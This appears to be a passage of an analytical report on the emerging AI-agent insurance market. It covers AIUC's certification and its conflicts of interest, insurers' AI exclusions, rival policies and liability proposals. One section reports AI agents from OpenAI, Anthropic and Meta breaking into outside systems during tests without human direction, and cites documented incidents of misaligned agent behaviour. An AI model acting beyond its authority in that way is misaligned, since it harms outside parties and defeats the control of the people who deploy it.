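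The first publicly known policy came in February 2026, when ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced that it was insured. AIUC called this the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. ElevenLabs made the narrower claim that it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1 for voice agents. The insurance trade article *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, published by Coverager, described even that as something the company was "claiming". Whether AIUC's broader claim is true depends on what counts as a policy for an agent, since the Canadian firm Armilla was already selling liability cover for AI systems through Lloyd's.

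ElevenLabs reported 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories but not how many the agents failed. Split evenly, that is about 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all 417 in a category, a tester could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about one in 140 similar tests. That is too imprecise to set a premium. Kvist said in an interview that he expected AIUC to lose money at first while it collected data.

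The announcement also gives no limit, price or exclusions for the insurance, so the size of the protection is unclear. ElevenLabs has more than three million voice agents in use. If one fault affected all of them, even a $50 million limit would come to about $17 per agent. ElevenLabs' own certificate also doesn't extend to everything its customers build. The company says agents on its platform are "up to 75%" of the way to certification, and that one customer, whose agent answers questions about property, completed the rest in four weeks.

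### The conflict of interest

Zeltser's most serious objection is to AIUC's business model. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that earn one. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could write a standard that its prospective customers can easily meet, test them leniently, and approve a doubtful agent to gain an insurance customer.

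The auditors provide only a partial check. AIUC decides which firms may do the work, and the seller picks one of them. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice, but it also says AIUC's team helps the seller close gaps and then tests the result. Bodies accredited to certify companies under ISO 42001 may not advise the companies they certify, because they would be judging their own work.

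Zeltser compares the arrangement to the issuer-pays model, in which the company that wants a rating pays the agency that gives it. Before 2008, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage-backed securities and could switch to a competitor if they expected a better rating. Many securities with the highest rating later collapsed, and the agencies kept their fees while the investors who had relied on the ratings bore the losses.

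AIUC's founders reply that their company is different because it also sells insurance. According to Zeltser, they argue that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, so it would be foolish to certify a bad one. But the carriers pay the claims, which makes this argument weaker than it would be if AIUC paid them. How much AIUC itself would lose depends on its terms with the carriers, which it has not disclosed.

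Firms in AIUC's position usually earn a commission, and some contracts also give them a share of the profit when claims are low. *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* (agentinsured-eu.pages.dev) describes one common arrangement, in which a firm called a coverholder has authority to issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates, whose capital backs the policies. AIUC may have a similar contract or a different one.

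The earlier invented example of 1,000 insured sellers, with $33.3 million in premiums and $20 million in expected claims, illustrates the difference. Suppose AIUC received a commission of 15%, or $5 million. If claims doubled to $40 million, the carriers would lose another $20 million and AIUC would still have its $5 million. Now add a profit share of 20%, and assume that the carriers have $5 million of other costs. In a normal year, AIUC's share would be:

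($33.3 million − $20 million − $5 million − $5 million) × 20% = about $0.7 million

If claims doubled, the profit would disappear and AIUC would lose that $0.7 million, or about three cents for each extra dollar of claims. A plain commission could make the conflict worse, because an agent that fails the tests brings in no premium. AIUC would then have a second reason, besides its certification fees, to let the agent pass.

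The founders' reply is more convincing over a longer period. Carriers that lost money on certified agents could raise their prices, demand stricter tests or stop working with AIUC, and without carriers it would have no insurance to sell. But the rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and they still overrated mortgage securities. Liability claims can take years to settle, and a lenient certifier can keep collecting fees in the meantime. Carriers can also misjudge risks, even with their own money at stake. Ambac, which insured mortgage securities, filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

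AIUC has disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1. If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, every certified agent may have it, and carriers that use the same test results will underestimate the same risk.

Buyers have some influence over the standard. TBPN Digest reported that about 100 security chiefs from large companies met every six weeks to help shape it, and Sensiba later put the group at more than 250. They have good reason to want strict rules, because a bad agent would harm their employers, but they only advise AIUC.

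The most promising outside check began in October 2026, when the AICPA joined AIUC in a new form of assurance. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. US accounting firms already need a licence and must follow professional rules on independence, which could make the audits harder to influence. But those rules apply to the accountants and would not by themselves cover AIUC's own tests, its decision to issue a certificate or its income from insurance.

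## Has the insurance market moved as the founders predicted?

In July 2025, Kvist told Fortune that insurance for AI agents was about to be big business. The founders expected it to become as common as cyber insurance, which pays for hacks and data breaches, and to lead sellers to adopt safer practices. By December 2026 a small market for such policies existed, but many large insurers were removing AI coverage from existing business policies.

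Nobody has published total premiums for agent insurance, so it can't be compared directly with cyber insurance. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, put the cyber market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects about $28 billion by 2030. If AI coverage reaches the founders' target of $500 billion by 2030, premiums would have to average 3% of policy limits, the top of the usual range, to match even the 2025 cyber market.

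Agent insurance could also become common without making agents safer. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a standard purchase. CSIS cites a study by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover during that time and rarely enforced good security. Trout replied that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.

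### AI exclusions in ordinary business policies

Most business policies don't mention AI, but they may still cover a loss that AI causes because they don't exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. The law firm Fenwick gives the examples of a cyber policy that covers a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions policy that covers a software failure. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026, meaning insurers had taken on that risk without charging for it.

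Insurers asked Verisk, which supplies them with data and policy wording, for a way to exclude generative AI risks, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk's subsidiary, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), drafted three exclusions that insurers could attach from January 2026 to general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims by outsiders. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and invasion of privacy, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes injury and damage from products a business has sold or work it has finished.

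The ISO definition of generative AI is broad enough to include agents, since they run on models that learn from data and produce responses. But general liability insurance does not usually cover mistakes that cost a customer only money. The maker of an agent that gives away refunds would claim under its errors and omissions policy, which the ISO forms do not change. The forms matter more to a company whose agent libels someone or gives advice that leads to an injury.

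Some insurers want to go further. W.R. Berkley proposed policy wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a defendant could then lose coverage just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August. By September the ISO wording was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Millions of US businesses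 buy liability insurance, so only a small share of policies carry the exclusions, even though regulators have approved most requests. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could make them the norm.

When an insurer excludes AI risks, AIUC gains a potential customer. A business with silent coverage pays nothing extra for it and has little reason to buy a separate policy. Once the insurer removes that cover, the business must buy it back or go without. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects this "repurchase demand", and cyber insurance grew in the same way. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. For a business that pays $20,000 for its existing policy, an extra 10% is $2,000, which might buy an add-on but probably not a large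 separate policy.

The same exclusions show that insurers doubt they can price the risk. An insurer that trusted its estimates could keep covering AI and charge more. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Past losses provide little basis for estimating future ones. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

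Trout and colleagues consider exclusions a healthy correction of mispriced cover, but also "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic, arguing in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber. That market has not developed far yet. Aon, another large broker, found that insurers were mainly changing policy wording and offering selective products instead of a broad new class of cover, according to TechInformed.

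### Harbor, Cowbell and the other entrants

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, announced a $10 million seed round on 13 October 2026 from Base10 Partners, Abstract and 8VC. It sells to companies that use agents, including banks and insurers, whereas AIUC deals mainly with companies that make them. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) explains that Harbor's software finds every agent a customer runs and measures the risk of each. The software checks each decision the agents make against the customer's rules and blocks those that break them. Harbor offers to insure the risk that remains.

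Harbor measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, which could catch problems that arise between AIUC's quarterly tests. Jesús Santos, one of Harbor's founders, said that assessing the risk at a single point in time "seems useless". But Harbor only blocks actions that break the customer's rules, so if a bank forgets to cap refunds, Harbor won't block a huge one.

Harbor has not announced a policy limit, a carrier or a list of the losses it covers. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that Harbor wants to cover the remaining risk with its own money. With $10 million, some of which must pay for staff and software, it could support only small policies unless an outside carrier joined it.

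Cowbell, which sells cyber insurance to small and medium-sized businesses, announced its AI liability policy in November. The policy pays after an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), these incidents include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output. The policy covers the customer's own losses and claims by other people. If a criminal tricked an agent into making a payment, the policy could replace money the business failed to recover. It could also pay the usage charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop.

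To choose which small firms to insure for AI liability, Cowbell assesses how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Cowbell has not said that customers need an outside certificate or live monitoring, and it has not published a limit for the policy. Its earlier cyber policy for larger companies, which also covers AI incidents, pays up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026).

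The new policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027, so it could not have produced any claims by December 2026. Cowbell will sell it on a "non-admitted" basis, which means state regulators do not approve its wording and prices in the usual way. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally do not pay its claims.

HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, offers AI liability insurance for the same losses that the broadest ISO form excludes. Independent Agent's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* says it covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's use of AI. Insurers that offer it with HSB can approve limits of up to $100,000 themselves, while Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million.

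These companies are not converging on one safety standard. AIUC requires its own certificate, Harbor relies on live monitoring, and Cowbell makes its own assessment. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Harbor and AIUC both link their requirements to the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

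Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with the NIST framework, ISO 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI certificate. Only AIUC-1 requires set scores in performance tests for certification. Trout and colleagues disclosed that several of them work for AIUC, but they advised insurers to reward "any robust standard", not just AIUC-1. Neither Harbor nor Cowbell has said it will require AIUC-1 the way fire insurers came to require the Underwriters Laboratories mark.

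### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies during tests. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* also reported that METR had documented 44 incidents of misaligned AI behaviour by May, involving agents from all the major developers.

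The attacks by the three companies' agents caused no reported damage, according to Rooprai and Saini, so they did not show how insurers would handle a large claim. They did expose a problem with policy definitions. A cyber policy usually pays after a particular security event, such as a hacker shutting down a server or an employee stealing data. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is neither a hacker nor an employee. CSIS noted that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

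By the end of August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing and rewording their cyber policies. Verisk had confirmed on 10 July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the incident cannot have prompted that work. The incident could, however, make insurers more willing to adopt the exclusions.

Insurers expect AI to bring more cyber claims. Aon forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks would involve generative AI by 2027. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, pointed out that ransomware attacks used to require a team, and that the cost of paying it limited which victims were worth attacking. Cheaper attacks would make small businesses more attractive targets. But these forecasts are mostly about criminals who use AI, while AIUC deals mainly with agents that make mistakes.

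For AI incidents more broadly, including both misuse and harmful output, AIUC's own analysis in the report by Trout and colleagues found that the number roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years:

Incidents: 2 × 2 = 4 times as many

Use: 4.5 × 4.5 = about 20 times as much

Incidents per unit of use: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, a fall of about 80%

That is good news for an insurer that charges by how much customers use their agents. One that charges by revenue or number of employees could face four times as many incidents for the same premium. The paper acknowledges that its data are noisy. It also predicts that the worst incidents will become more expensive, citing a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits.

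### Laws that would increase demand

Contracts already leave much of the risk with businesses that use AI. OpenAI's standard terms, as CSIS quotes them, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that had paid OpenAI $60,000 in that period and then lost a $1 million lawsuit over an agent's bad advice could recover at most $60,000. It would have to cover the rest itself or through insurance.

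CSIS wants the government to make that insurance easier to sell. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. State and federal officials would review how broad exclusions should be, and insurers would have to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. The government would also license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and it would prepare to share the cost of catastrophic losses. CSIS argues that this guarantee would cost nothing without such losses. But a guarantee can create moral hazard even before anyone claims on it, and CSIS itself cites evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme has done so.

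Trout's article for the Institute for Law & AI puts more weight on liability. He wants AI companies to disclose more about their safeguards and incidents, and he wants clearer law on who pays for a catastrophe. If these measures don't produce enough cover, he would consider compulsory insurance and government support for the largest losses. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the market won't work well without such help. This is a significant concession from someone at AIUC, whose founders presented insurance as a faster alternative to regulation.

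Connecticut has gone furthest with independent verifiers. A law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. AI companies can choose whether to take part, and a successful verification will count as evidence in their favour if someone sues them. Verification would give insurers better information, which could lower premiums, but companies that expect to win more lawsuits may decide they need less cover.

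Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objected in AI Frontiers that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once did with rating agencies. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers judging their safety would lose money if they were wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. CSIS, whose research received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier model, replied that verifiers would need a public licence. It added that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they verify. But a verifier would still want the developer's repeat business. Weil admits that under his own proposal, an insurer could not pay for a catastrophe larger than its capital, so its premiums would not reflect the full danger.

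Compulsory insurance would create demand, but mainly among developers of the most advanced models, who were not AIUC's first market. That growth would also be little evidence for the founders' claim that buyers and insurers can raise standards without waiting for governments.

### The missing claims data

Neither AIUC nor its carriers have published the number or cost of the claims they have paid. Abraham and Sharkey note that insurers already pay some AI claims, but those fall under older policies and don't show what AIUC's policies have paid. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report the number of AI policies in force, the premiums and the loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes to claims). US regulators already collect such figures for cyber insurance.

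Even those totals would not show whether certification makes agents safer. Insurers would have to compare certified and uncertified agents, and nobody has published such a comparison. If 2% of uncertified sellers had a claim each year and certification halved that rate, insurers would need about 2,300 sellers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. They would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

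AIUC has not published the size of any premium discount for safer agents either. For comparison, Trout and colleagues report that US anaesthetists who adopted recommended safety practices received discounts of 15% to 25% on their malpractice insurance. A discount of that size on the $33,300 premium in the earlier hypothetical example would save the seller of an agent about $5,000 to $8,300 a year.
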